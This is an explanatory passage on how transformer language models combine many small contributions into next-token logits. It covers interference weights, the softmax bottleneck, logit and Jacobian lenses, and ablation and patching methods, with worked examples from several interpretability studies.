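| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The largest overlap depends on the number of vectors only through its logarithm, so a modest increase in dimensions makes room for far more directions. The post uses 10 trillion as an upper limit on the number of concepts a model could plausibly store, about one for each token of its training text.

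Training can arrange vectors better than chance does, and a careful arrangement could avoid the largest overlaps. But no arrangement of 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions can bring the root mean square of their cosines, a measure of the typical overlap, below about 0.06.

### Signal and noise

Suppose that 16 contributions each add 1 to the logit of the right token, in a model with 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each contribution also adds a small accidental amount, positive or negative and typically about 1/16 in size, to the logit of every other token. If these amounts are independent, they partly cancel, and their total for any one wrong token has a typical size of √16 × 1/16 = 0.25. The largest total among the wrong tokens is about four times that, or 1, compared with 16 for the right token.

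| Contributions | Right token | Luckiest wrong token, independent overlaps | Luckiest wrong token, identical overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 64 | 64 | 2 | 16 |

A single contribution raises the right token's score only about four times as much as it raises the score of the wrong token that gains most by chance. If the overlaps are independent, this ratio grows with the square root of the number of contributions, so spreading the same support over more of them reduces the interference without reducing the signal. For example, 16 independent contributions that each add 1 to the right token's score add 16 in total, while the wrong token that gains most receives about 1. A single contribution 16 times as strong would also add 16 to the right token's score, but the wrong token that gains most would receive about 4.

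The last column shows the case where every contribution overlaps with the same wrong tokens. The overlaps don't cancel, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1 however many contributions there are. Two heads that copy from the same word may write similar vectors, so real contributions probably fall somewhere between the two columns. With 16 contributions, even a correlation of 0.2 between the overlaps of any two roughly doubles the luckiest wrong token's gain, from 1 to about 2. At that correlation, adding more contributions can't raise the ratio above about 9 to 1.

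Useful overlap doesn't cancel either. Each contribution that raises "Volga" through the river direction also raises every other river name, so the highest-scoring wrong tokens are likely to be related to the right one. In the Colosseum example, the tokens ranked just below "Italy" were "Albania" and "Rome".

The same arithmetic works much less well for a vector that has to raise many tokens. Suppose one vector is the sum of 16 directions, one for each of 16 plausible next tokens. Each of these tokens gains about 1. The highest-gaining of the remaining tokens also gains about 1, because its small accidental overlaps with the 16 directions add up. The model can't distinguish that token from a plausible continuation using this vector alone, so other parts of the model have to correct the error.

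### Interference weights

Overlap between features also affects the connections between components. If one component writes a vector to the residual stream and a later one reads it, the strength of their connection is the dot product of the direction written and the direction read. Researchers call this number a virtual weight, because the model doesn't store it separately. Two components with unrelated functions can have a large virtual weight just because their directions overlap.

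In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these connections using the 2022 toy models. One network, which passed 100 features through 20 dimensions, had 10,000 virtual weights between features but only 2,000 stored numbers to produce them, so it couldn't set each weight independently. To separate real connections from accidental ones, they measured how much the network's loss would change without each weight. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

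In that network, a researcher could have found most of the real weights by looking for large ones. But in a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the real and interference weights were similar in size. In another test, the features were split into two groups that were never active together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very negative. This makes sense if training places the worst overlaps where they do the least harm. Olah and colleagues call these results preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

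### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a transformer trained on real text, about 98 million tokens of English and computer code. The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, and about 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and its residual stream has 256 dimensions, the same sizes as in the calculation above.

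The model has no normalisation, so every logit is an exact sum of three parts. One comes directly from the last token's embedding and position vector, one from attention, and one from the feed-forward layer.

The training text includes some paper titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. When the text ends in the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Turner and colleagues applied the unembedding to each path separately and found that no single path ranked "E" first.

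| Path | Token with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Direct | "Mrs" (with a space before it) |
| Attention | "ely" |
| Feed-forward | "ATION" |
| All three added | "E" |

The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that every path scores fairly high. This is the same pattern as in the Volga example, but in a trained transformer and with paths through the model instead of context words. However, the three paths are not independent, because the feed-forward layer's input includes attention's output. Each path also combines several smaller contributions, some of which might favour "E" by themselves.

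Some of the high scores make partial sense. "ATION" is in capitals and is a common English ending, although "ACETYLCHOLINATION" isn't a technical term. "Mrs" and "ely" are harder to explain. So is "utions", which has the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" itself but never follows "IN" in the training text. The direct path as a whole favours "Mrs" instead because it also includes the position vector.

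#### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find out which weights are useful, Turner and colleagues first rewrote the model as a set of connections, called virtual weights, between recognisable units. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 features, added a correction term for what the features failed to reproduce, and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. The result had about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

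They then measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight that leads directly to a token's logit, they estimate this as

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² × p × (1 − p)

Here w is the virtual weight, s is how active its source is, and p is the probability of the target token. For a weight from "IN", s is 1 when the last token is "IN" and 0 otherwise. A large weight has almost no effect if its target is always very improbable when its source is active. For example, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.001% has an effectiveness of 0.00002 in that context. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is 4,000 times as much.

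The helpfulness of a weight is the average amount by which the loss rises when the researchers remove it. For a weight that leads directly to a logit, the change in loss at a position where the source token is present is

log(1 − p × (1 − exp(−w))), plus w if the target is the actual next token

The first part is negative for any positive weight, because removing the weight moves probability from the target to the other tokens. The second part outweighs it when the target is the correct next token. Since "utions" is never the correct next token after "IN", the second part never applies. The weight is therefore harmful, because removing it can only lower the loss.

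The weight from "IN" to "utions" does very little harm in practice, because the other paths lower the score of "utions" so much. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked those weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top places and "E" rose to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other leading tokens were also plausible continuations in capitals.

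Turner and colleagues attribute the large "utions" weight to the shortage of dimensions, since a model that could set every connection separately would have no reason to make this one large. The direct connections between tokens alone make up nearly 17 million virtual weights, but the embedding and unembedding together contain only about 2 million numbers. The vector for "IN" also has to raise several continuations at once, and in that situation the largest accidental overlap can raise an unrelated token as much as a plausible one. Insufficient training might also be part of the explanation. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have shrunk this weight, although it could never have removed all such overlaps.

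Some large weights are helpful. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text led to a full stop used in East Asian writing and to fragments of Chinese characters, and these weights were very helpful. Ranking weights by effectiveness also misses some harmful ones. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and related languages, this ranking moved Arabic tokens down the list but left some harmful weights near the top.

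#### How many weights the model needs

If many virtual weights are accidents with little effect, the model should work without them. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text outside the training set.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

An increase of 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1%, and 0.07 nats raises it by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage than removing the least effective weights first. When only 1% of the weights remained, about as many as the original model has parameters, even removing the least effective weights first damaged the model badly.

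In this model, interference adds many small errors, but the strongest effects on the output are nearly all useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, and their combined benefit was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, more than twice the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that tokens and individual features aren't the best units for describing these weights, and that directions for broader categories, such as languages or parts of speech, might need fewer connections.

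#### What carries over to larger models

The study shows that a transformer trained on ordinary text can have a large connection that only ever makes its predictions worse. This connection runs directly from one token to another, so the example doesn't depend on a disputed method of finding features. The study also gives an example in which the sum of three paths gives the highest score to a token that none of the three ranks first.

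The numbers may not apply to large models. A model with many layers has far more paths from each token to the logits, and most include non-linear steps. Normalisation also rescales every contribution by an amount that depends on the context, so the virtual weights are no longer fixed. More dimensions reduce the typical accidental overlap, but a large model also stores many more features and may have more of them active at once. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but couldn't confirm it. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight was impractical even for the tiny model.

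### Predictions that no vector can produce

A shortage of dimensions also limits which sets of probabilities a model can output. The limit is easiest to see in a pattern that useful overlap creates. Suppose that "king" differs from "man" by the same vector as "queen" differs from "woman":

u_king − u_man = u_queen − u_woman

Taking the dot product with any final vector gives the same relation between the logits:

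logit(king) + logit(woman) = logit(queen) + logit(man)

Since the softmax turns sums into products, the probabilities must satisfy

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

After "A king and a woman came in. The first to speak was the", a good prediction would give "king" and "woman" about 50% each and almost nothing to "queen" and "man". The product of the first two probabilities would then be 0.25 and the product of the other two nearly zero. These products must be equal, so no final vector can produce this prediction. If "king" and "woman" are equally probable, neither can have more than 25%. The 2023 paper on pointer networks uses these four words as a simple example of the problem. According to that paper, Chang and McCallum generalised the example in 2022 to other predictions that need several separate peaks. In a real model the four vectors won't match exactly, so the limit on these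 words is weaker.

Every model with more tokens than dimensions has restrictions of this kind. With V tokens and D dimensions, the log probabilities must satisfy at least V − D − 1 linear equations in every context. For gpt-oss-120b, which has 201,088 tokens, that is about 198,000 equations.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and stated it in terms of the rank of a table. The table holds the true log-probabilities, with a row for every context and a column for every token. Its rank is the smallest number of patterns that can be scaled and added to produce every row. If the rank is greater than D + 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context, however it computes its final vectors. Yang and colleagues hypothesised that the table for natural language has a very high rank and that the softmax therefore limits language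 models in practice.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) reports that language models' logits keep a low-dimensional structure even over sequences of several future tokens. This finding describes what models output, not what accurate predictions would require.

#### Does it affect the chosen token?

Two dimensions are enough, in principle, to make any token the most probable. Godey and Artzi prove that a suitable set of two-dimensional output vectors can match the correct probability of every context's top token to any precision. For example, the unembedding vectors could lie at different points on a circle, each with a length of 1. A final vector that points towards one of them gives that token the highest logit. Lengthening the final vector raises the token's probability from an equal share towards 100%, so for each probability in between, there is a length that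 gives it.

A token can still be impossible to choose because of where its vector lies. For example, if the vector is exactly halfway between two others, the token's logit is always the average of theirs, so it can never be the highest. Godey and Artzi cite 2022 research that found such problems are rare in real language models.

Sampling depends on more than the top token. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) proved that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens, and their experiments with random and trained matrices supported this. The remaining errors would therefore fall mostly on unlikely tokens. They also derived limits on how many probabilities any output matrix can set.

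*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the 2017 hypothesis on real text. Izzo counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 contexts in Pythia's training data, and how often. He then fitted final vectors and output vectors to these frequencies as closely as possible, without requiring a transformer to compute them. The vectors had 2,560 dimensions, the width of Pythia-2.8b. The fitted probabilities were far closer to the real frequencies than those of any trained Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters.

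So for these contexts, the number of output dimensions explains little of the models' error. The sample is much smaller than the roughly 300 billion predictions each model made during training, and a larger set of contexts might need more dimensions. Izzo points out that the frequencies come from about 254 billion occurrences in the text, but leaves open whether the result would hold for more contexts. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) sums up the research by saying the bottleneck "partly" limits what models can express in practice.

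#### The cost during training

Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does more damage while a model is learning. After each prediction, the training method calculates the gradient, a list with one number per token showing how that token's logit should change. To adjust the earlier layers, the method has to convert this into a shorter list, with one number per dimension of the residual stream. The conversion loses any part of the desired change that a different final vector couldn't produce.

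In five families of models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, the part of the gradient that disappeared had 95% to 99% of the length of the whole. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their lengths don't add up to 100%. If the lost part has 99% of the length, the surviving part still has about 14%. A random choice of directions would keep about 12% in a model with 65 tokens per dimension, like the smallest GPT-2. Godey and Artzi found that a relatively small number of well-chosen directions could capture 50% to 70% of the signal, so trained output matrices are far from the best choice for capturing it.

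One experiment measured the effect on learning by training eight models with about 2 billion parameters each. All had the same transformer layers, 4,096 dimensions wide, but different limits on the rank of the output matrix, from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest rank reached the final loss of the lowest-rank model with a sixteenth as much training text. A rank of 32 is much smaller than the width of the models described in earlier sections, so this comparison exaggerates how much a limited rank slows learning in practice. The models with ranks of 2,048 and 4,096 differed by 0.55 points in their average score on standard tests.

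Godey and Artzi also invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol throughout. A transformer can represent this rule perfectly, whatever the number of symbols. Their 576-dimensional model learned the rule easily with a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols, but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate they tried. They tested several ways of reducing the loss of gradient without redesigning the output layer, and all of them slowed training.

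## How researchers measure and describe each contribution

Turner and colleagues could measure individual connections because their model had only one layer and no normalisation. For larger models, researchers usually start with direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into parts, as in the toy Colosseum example.

### Direct logit attribution

The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and record each component's output at the last position and the divisor that the final normalisation used.
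2. Divide each output by that same divisor, and take its dot product with the unembedding vectors of the candidate tokens.
3. From each result, subtract the component's average over the whole vocabulary, or compare the results for two candidate tokens.

The third step removes any amount that a component adds to every logit, since the softmax would cancel it anyway.

In the invented Colosseum example, the final vector was (7, 1), the divisor was 5, and the attention outputs added up to (4, 1). Suppose a single head produced all of that output, copying (3, 0) from "Colosseum" and (1, 1) from "country".

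| Source of the contribution | Italy | Albania | tennis | Italy minus average | Italy minus Albania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "of" | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Attention, from "Colosseum" | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Attention, from "country" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.07 | −0.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.13 | −0.4 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1.67 | 1 |

The feed-forward layers add 1.2 to Italy's logit, as much as the head copies from "Colosseum". But they raise the logits of all three tokens, Albania's the most, so they reduce Italy's lead over Albania by 0.4. The embedding of "of" adds nothing to Italy's logit but lowers the other two, so it contributes more than any other part to Italy's lead over Albania. The largest part of Italy's lead over "tennis" comes from "Colosseum" (1.8 out of 4). An attribution therefore depends on which tokens are compared,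 and a researcher has to choose a comparison that suits the purpose.

The two attention rows use the fact that a head's output has one term for each source position. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* applies this split to every layer of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and compares tokens that differ in one grammatical respect. In one example, the method traced GPT-2 Small's correct choice between "has" and "have" to "report", the noun the verb had to agree with.

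### Why probabilities don't split the same way

A component's contribution to a probability depends on what the other components have already added. If the four tokens in the Volga example start with equal logits, Volga has a probability of 25%. Adding the logits from "Russian" raises this to 26%, and then adding those from "river" raises it to 79%. "River" seems to contribute over 50 percentage points and "Russian" only about 1. If the logits from "river" are added first, the figures are reversed. In both orders, each word adds exactly 3 to Volga's logit.

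Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, assign probability changes anyway by following the order of the model's own layers. They apply the unembedding and the softmax to the residual stream before and after each attention or feed-forward step:

change from a step = probability after the step − probability before it

The probability after each step is also the probability before the next one, so the changes add up exactly to the final probability once the starting embedding and the final normalisation have their own terms. The normalisation needs a term because the intermediate calculations leave it out.

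The heads in a layer all work at the same time, so there is no order to follow within a layer. Lu and colleagues instead divide the layer's change among its heads by a rule:

share of head h = exp(z_h) / sum of exp(z_j) over all heads j in the layer

Here z_h is the head's direct contribution to the token's logit. These shares are always positive. If one head adds 2 to the logit and another subtracts 2, the first gets 98% of the change and the second 2%. If the layer raised the probability by 10 percentage points, the second head would get credit for 0.2 points, even though it lowered the logit.

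Lu and colleagues then divide each head's share among the source tokens in proportion to their attention weights. This ignores what the head copies from each token, so a token with a high weight and a tiny value vector still gets a large share.

Researchers designed the method to detect unsupported statements in answers that a model writes from retrieved documents. For Llama2-7B, an answer was more likely to contain such statements if the documents contributed little to its nouns, or if the final normalisation contributed a lot to its numbers. These patterns can help with detection even if the shares don't measure what caused each word.

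### The logit lens and its trained variants

The vector at a given layer is the sum of the contributions up to that layer. The logit lens, which a forum writer called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and unembedding to this vector. This gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer, so researchers can see the model's final prediction move up the list from layer to layer.

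In early layers the list is often meaningless, because the model may store information in directions that later layers will change before the unembedding. Trained lenses, such as the tuned lens of 2023, correct for this with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

lens prediction = softmax(W_U norm(x + Ax + b))

Here x is the unfinished vector and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Training adjusts A and b until the prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. If A and b are both zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

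The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to the unfinished vector to show which tokens already score highest. A trained lens instead measures how well a separate linear function can predict the model's final output from that vector. An accurate prediction doesn't mean that the model has already selected the token.

### Three phases of a prediction

Lombardo and colleagues used trained lenses to compare the layers of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained a lens for every layer on 226 million tokens and took measurements on about 16 million other tokens.

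For each layer, the researchers found the directions in which the matrix A makes its largest corrections, and measured how similar these directions were between neighbouring layers. The similarity rose over the first layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and fell towards the end. They divided the model into three phases at the two bends in the similarity curve, and called them Seeding Multiplexing, Hoisting Overriding and Focal Convergence.

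| | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the layers | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Trained lens ranks the final token first | 20% to 35% of positions | rising to about 56% | still rising |
| Logit lens ranks the final token first | about 1% | 3% to 10% | 30% to 50% |

In the first phase, the residual stream vectors spread over more and more directions. In the second, the spread barely changed in seven of the eight models, while the trained lens predicted the final token more often. In the third, the layers' updates became up to ten times longer and, in most of the models, spread over fewer directions. The logit lens began to work then, which suggests that the last layers write the prediction in the form that the unembedding uses.

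The second phase was longer in deeper models, while the other two phases took up a nearly fixed number of layers. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that extra layers mostly help a model choose between candidates.

They interpret the first phase as the model storing several candidates in overlapping directions. A simpler explanation may be that the trained lens succeeds early because of what it learned during its own training. Even a model with no layers can guess many next tokens from the current one, and a lens can learn the same associations. The token the model eventually predicts could therefore rank highly even if the model has not yet used the association. The paper also gives different starting points, about 20% in its introduction and between 28% and 33% at layer 1 in its results.

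The boundaries between the phases partly reflect the method, which looks for exactly one bend in each half of the model. The lens results changed smoothly across both boundaries. Lombardo and colleagues also note that they did not intervene in the models, so their evidence is correlational.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a lens from cause and effect instead of training it to guess the output. They calculated how a tiny change in the vector at one layer would change the vectors at the final layer. For vectors, these rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. They averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts:

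J = average of (change in final vector at position t′) / (change in this layer's vector at position t)

The average includes position t itself and every later position t′ in the prompt. The lens then uses J in place of all the remaining layers:

lens prediction = softmax(W_U norm(Jx))

A token therefore ranks highly if vectors like x tend to make the model produce it, immediately or later in the text. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

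Gurnee and colleagues found that this lens often shows intermediate steps, while the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead. For example, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The readout of the middle layers included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The sum in parentheses, 21, reached the top of the lens's list first, soon after layer 71 on a scale where the first layer is 0 and the last is 100. The product, 42, followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Interventions confirmed that the model used these values at the depths where the lens showed them.

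The readouts were mostly meaningless in the first third of each model and switched to the next token in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails there. The lens is also limited because each of its directions corresponds to a single token. A concept such as "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words, and the readout doesn't show how the words relate.

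The directions the lens picks out also make up only a small part of each vector. When Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the vectors from about 25 lens directions at a time, those directions never explained more than 10% of the variation beyond what random directions explained.

#### From "carry" to 9

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, applied the Jacobian lens to Olmo-3-7B as it read worked additions. One addition contained the line "8+1 (carry) = 9". Just before the "1", the five highest-ranked tokens at layer 23 were all forms of the word "carry", and the top one had a probability of only 7.4%. The token "1" ranked 82nd, with a probability of 0.06%. Just before the result, the lens gave "9" a probability of 84.8%.

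The word "carry" comes immediately after the "1", and the lens includes effects on later tokens, which helps explain the first readout. That readout matches the topic of the text at that point but not the next number.

Even a concentrated readout can be wrong about the next token. In "6+8+1=15", the lens ranked 14, the sum without the carry, above the actual next token, 15, at all four stages of the model's training that Dalton tested. In the final model, 14 had a probability of 3.0% and 15 had 1.2%.

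These results also depend on how the researcher converts the vector into tokens. Dalton used a lens fitted to the base model, before its training to follow instructions. In the final model's vectors, the correct carry digit had a median rank of 2 with the base model's unembedding and normalisation, but 49,591 with the final model's own. The examples came from 30 carry steps that Dalton chose because they strongly affected later text, so they don't show how often such readouts occur.

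### Erasure and indirect effects

Both direct logit attribution and the lenses can show a contribution that never affects the answer. Suppose an early head adds 3 to the logit of "Rome" because a middle layer uses that information, and a later head removes it by adding −3. Under direct logit attribution, the first head would appear to promote "Rome" and the second to suppress it. If a researcher removed the first head, the second would have nothing to erase, so the final logit of "Rome" would stay the same.

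Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found heads in a four-layer transformer that, like the second head, consistently removed what earlier heads had written. Direct logit attribution gave misleading results because it did not account for this removal. The researchers see the removal as a form of memory management, since the residual stream has a limited number of dimensions and clearing one makes room for new information.

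The opposite error is to overlook a component that matters a great deal. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates a head's effect into two parts, leaving out normalisation:

logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

Here a is the head's output, and R(a) is what later components compute from the residual stream that contains a. The first term is the direct effect, and direct logit attribution measures only this term. The second term includes every indirect effect. Because R is not linear, no similar shortcut gives the second term exactly.

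A feature can affect the prediction mainly through later layers. For example, the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku had little direct effect on the logits but a large indirect one. Similarly, the direction for "spider" helps predict "8" only if later layers use it to recall how many legs a spider has.

To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the model's vectors and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6". If this happened only because the "ant" direction contained some of the direction for "6", swapping the animals would work at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. Across a set of similar prompts, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, so the model had used the concept before it had the answer.

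### Source positions hold mixed information

Splitting a head's output by source position doesn't show which words the information first came from, because earlier layers have already mixed information between positions.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* illustrates the problem with the phrase "Once upon a", which a model continues with "time". Suppose the head adds 10 to the logit of "time" from the vector at "upon" and 4 from the vector at "a". If half of the first vector and a quarter of the second came from the word "upon", then "upon" should get

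10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6

The paper estimates these proportions for every layer and multiplies them together to trace each contribution back to the original tokens. The proportions for each vector must add up to one.

The researchers tested the method on sentences in which a grammatical rule identifies the word that should decide the answer, such as the subject of a verb. They checked how highly each method ranked that word. Both the simple split by position and the version that traces mixing did better than methods based on gradients or on deleting words from the prompt. Tracing the mixing helped most when the deciding word was far from the verb.

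This test assumes that the model follows the same rule as a grammarian. The researchers left out sentences like "Many people have hidden away", because the model could tell from either "many" or "people" that the verb should be plural. Fixed proportions also can't describe a neuron that responds only to two words together. If the vector at "Jordan" contains information that neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" supplies alone, any division of it between them is arbitrary.

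### Ablation and patching

Researchers can test whether a component matters by changing it and rerunning the rest of the model. Ablation removes the component's output or replaces it with something uninformative. Unlike direct logit attribution, ablation also measures the component's indirect effects through later layers.

The measured effect of removing a component depends on what replaces its output. Setting the output to zero can give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training, and that alone may cause some of the damage to the prediction. Replacing the output with its average keeps what the component adds in every context and removes only what is specific to the current one.

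Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt. For example, a researcher could run the Colosseum prompt and a version about the Parthenon, then copy the vector at "Parthenon" into the first run at "Colosseum". If the model now answered "Greece", the copied vector would be enough to change the country. If it still answered "Italy", later positions might already have received the information from "Colosseum", or other components might have outweighed the copied vector.

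Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "spider" and "ant" is similar but changes only two directions within a vector. On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate concept, such swaps made the expected new answer the most probable in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Although these swaps succeeded, a concept in the readout doesn't always affect the answer. The researchers also showed the model eight passages, each in an identifiable language, and swapped the concept of that language for another while the model read a question. After a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout both when they asked for an author who wrote in that language and when they asked the model to continue the passage. Swapping it for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

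#### When other components compensate

Removing one component can have little effect because another takes over, which researchers call self-repair. In 2022, researchers studied GPT-2 Small on sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the drink. When they removed the heads that copied "Mary" to the last position, other heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name instead.

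Normalisation can also compensate, as it did in the toy Colosseum example when removing the feed-forward outputs shrank the divisor.

The next table shows why a researcher may have to remove components together as well as separately. In each row, two invented components, A and B, give a token a lead of 4 over the next-highest-scoring token. The other columns show how much of this lead disappears when the researcher removes A, B or both.

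| How A and B work | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| They work only together | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Either can do all the work | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing the components one at a time would make both look unimportant in the last row. In the middle row, the separate effects add up to 8, twice the actual lead.

Dalton's experiments with written reasoning gave a result similar to the one in the last row. Dalton stopped the model from attending to a line in which it applied a carry, and this disrupted its next steps little more than hiding a random line did. Perhaps the model could recover the carry from the previous line, where it had first worked out the value. When Dalton hid both lines, the final model's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when Dalton hid two random lines. Hiding both lines also changed other digits and sometimes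 stopped the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not explain the whole drop.

#### When an intervention fails

Dalton also tried to change the carry inside the model. Simple classifiers could detect from the model's vectors whether a column had an incoming carry. For 64 pairs of additions with opposite carries, Dalton then copied the vectors of eight tokens at layer 27 from one addition to the other. This should have changed only one digit of the answer, but it never produced the expected answer.

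A second method learned which part of the vector to swap. Swapping that part produced the expected answer in 12.5% of cases in the final model and 1.6% at an earlier stage of training. So a classifier may detect information that the model doesn't use in that form. But the model may still use carries, since the relevant vectors could be in other layers or positions, or the information could be spread over several vectors.

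An intervention can also succeed for a reason the researcher didn't have in mind. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 90 prompts with an unstated concept. Without using the lens, they found a direction for each concept and split it into the part that lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. But when they held the matching lens directions at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials. Most of the remainder's apparent effect had come from later layers using it to rebuild the concept in the lens directions.

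### Five descriptions of the same process

Researchers describe these measurements in several ways, which imply different things about the model.

| Description | What it asserts | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Each token or component adds its own amount to each candidate's logit, whatever the others do | The additivity test gives a result other than zero |
| Promotion and suppression | A component directly raises or lowers the logits of particular tokens | Its effect on those tokens depends entirely on later components |
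| Constructive interference | Several contributions raise the same logit and together give that token the lead | One contribution provides the whole lead, or none raises the logit separately |
| Iterative refinement | Each layer improves the current prediction of the next token | Middle layers compute something other than candidates for the next token |
| Circuits of features | Particular features activate others, which lead to the prediction | Changing a feature fails to change the later features and the answer as expected |

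"Votes" is the easiest description to understand, but readers may take it to mean that the candidate with the most first-choice votes wins, whereas Volga won without ranking first for either word. Readers may also assume that the contributions are independent, but in "not good so frown", "not" affected the prediction only by changing how much attention a head gave to "good".

That example is consistent with describing components as promoting or suppressing tokens. The head that attended to "good" raised the logit of "frown", whether or not its output depended on the other words. This description fits entropy neurons poorly, since they mainly rescale all the logits by changing the normalization divisor. It is also incomplete for a component whose output a later head erases.

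Constructive interference describes the final sum but not how its parts arose. It fits the sum in the Volga example, and it would fit equally well if each part had come from a long chain of non-linear steps. To support this description, a researcher has to show that several contributions raise the chosen token relative to its rivals. High scores for the token in every part are not enough. In the Colosseum table, for example, the feed-forward layers raised Italy's logit but reduced its lead over Albania.

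Lombardo and colleagues' averages fit iterative refinement, since the trained lens recovered the final token more often with each phase. Gurnee and colleagues' arithmetic example fits less well, because the model needed 21 and 42 as steps in the calculation, and neither was an early guess at 49. The two findings are compatible, because most tokens in ordinary text don't require a calculation with several steps, and an average over millions of tokens could hide the few that do.

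Circuits of features give the most detailed predictions, so interventions can test them most directly. In the circuit for the Dallas prompt, replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento, as predicted. Dalton's similar attempts to swap a carry failed, although column addition requires carries. The model may add in some other way, or it may represent the carry in a form that neither method could isolate.

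## Cases in which several partial signals select one token

Four studies trace predictions that depend on several partial signals. The tasks are recalling a fact, listing answers without repeating any, solving a Sudoku puzzle and avoiding a forbidden word. In each, plain addition accounts for only part of the computation.

### The additive motif

Chughtai and colleagues used the Colosseum prompt to study how Pythia-2.8b recalls facts. Each prompt in their study combines a subject, such as "The Colosseum", with a relation, such as "is in the country of". For each prompt, they compiled one list of tokens that are facts about the subject ("Rome", "ancient", "ruins") and another of possible answers to the relation ("Albania", "Egypt", "Greece"). "Italy" belongs on both lists.

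They found that different parts of the model raise the tokens on each list, and that "Italy" wins because it gains from both. They called this pattern the additive motif and gave three conditions for it:

1. Several components independently raise the right answer's logit, relative to the average token.
2. These components raise clearly different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions add up on the right answer, which need not be the top token of any single component.

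The second condition excludes a model that only becomes more certain by adding two identical components.

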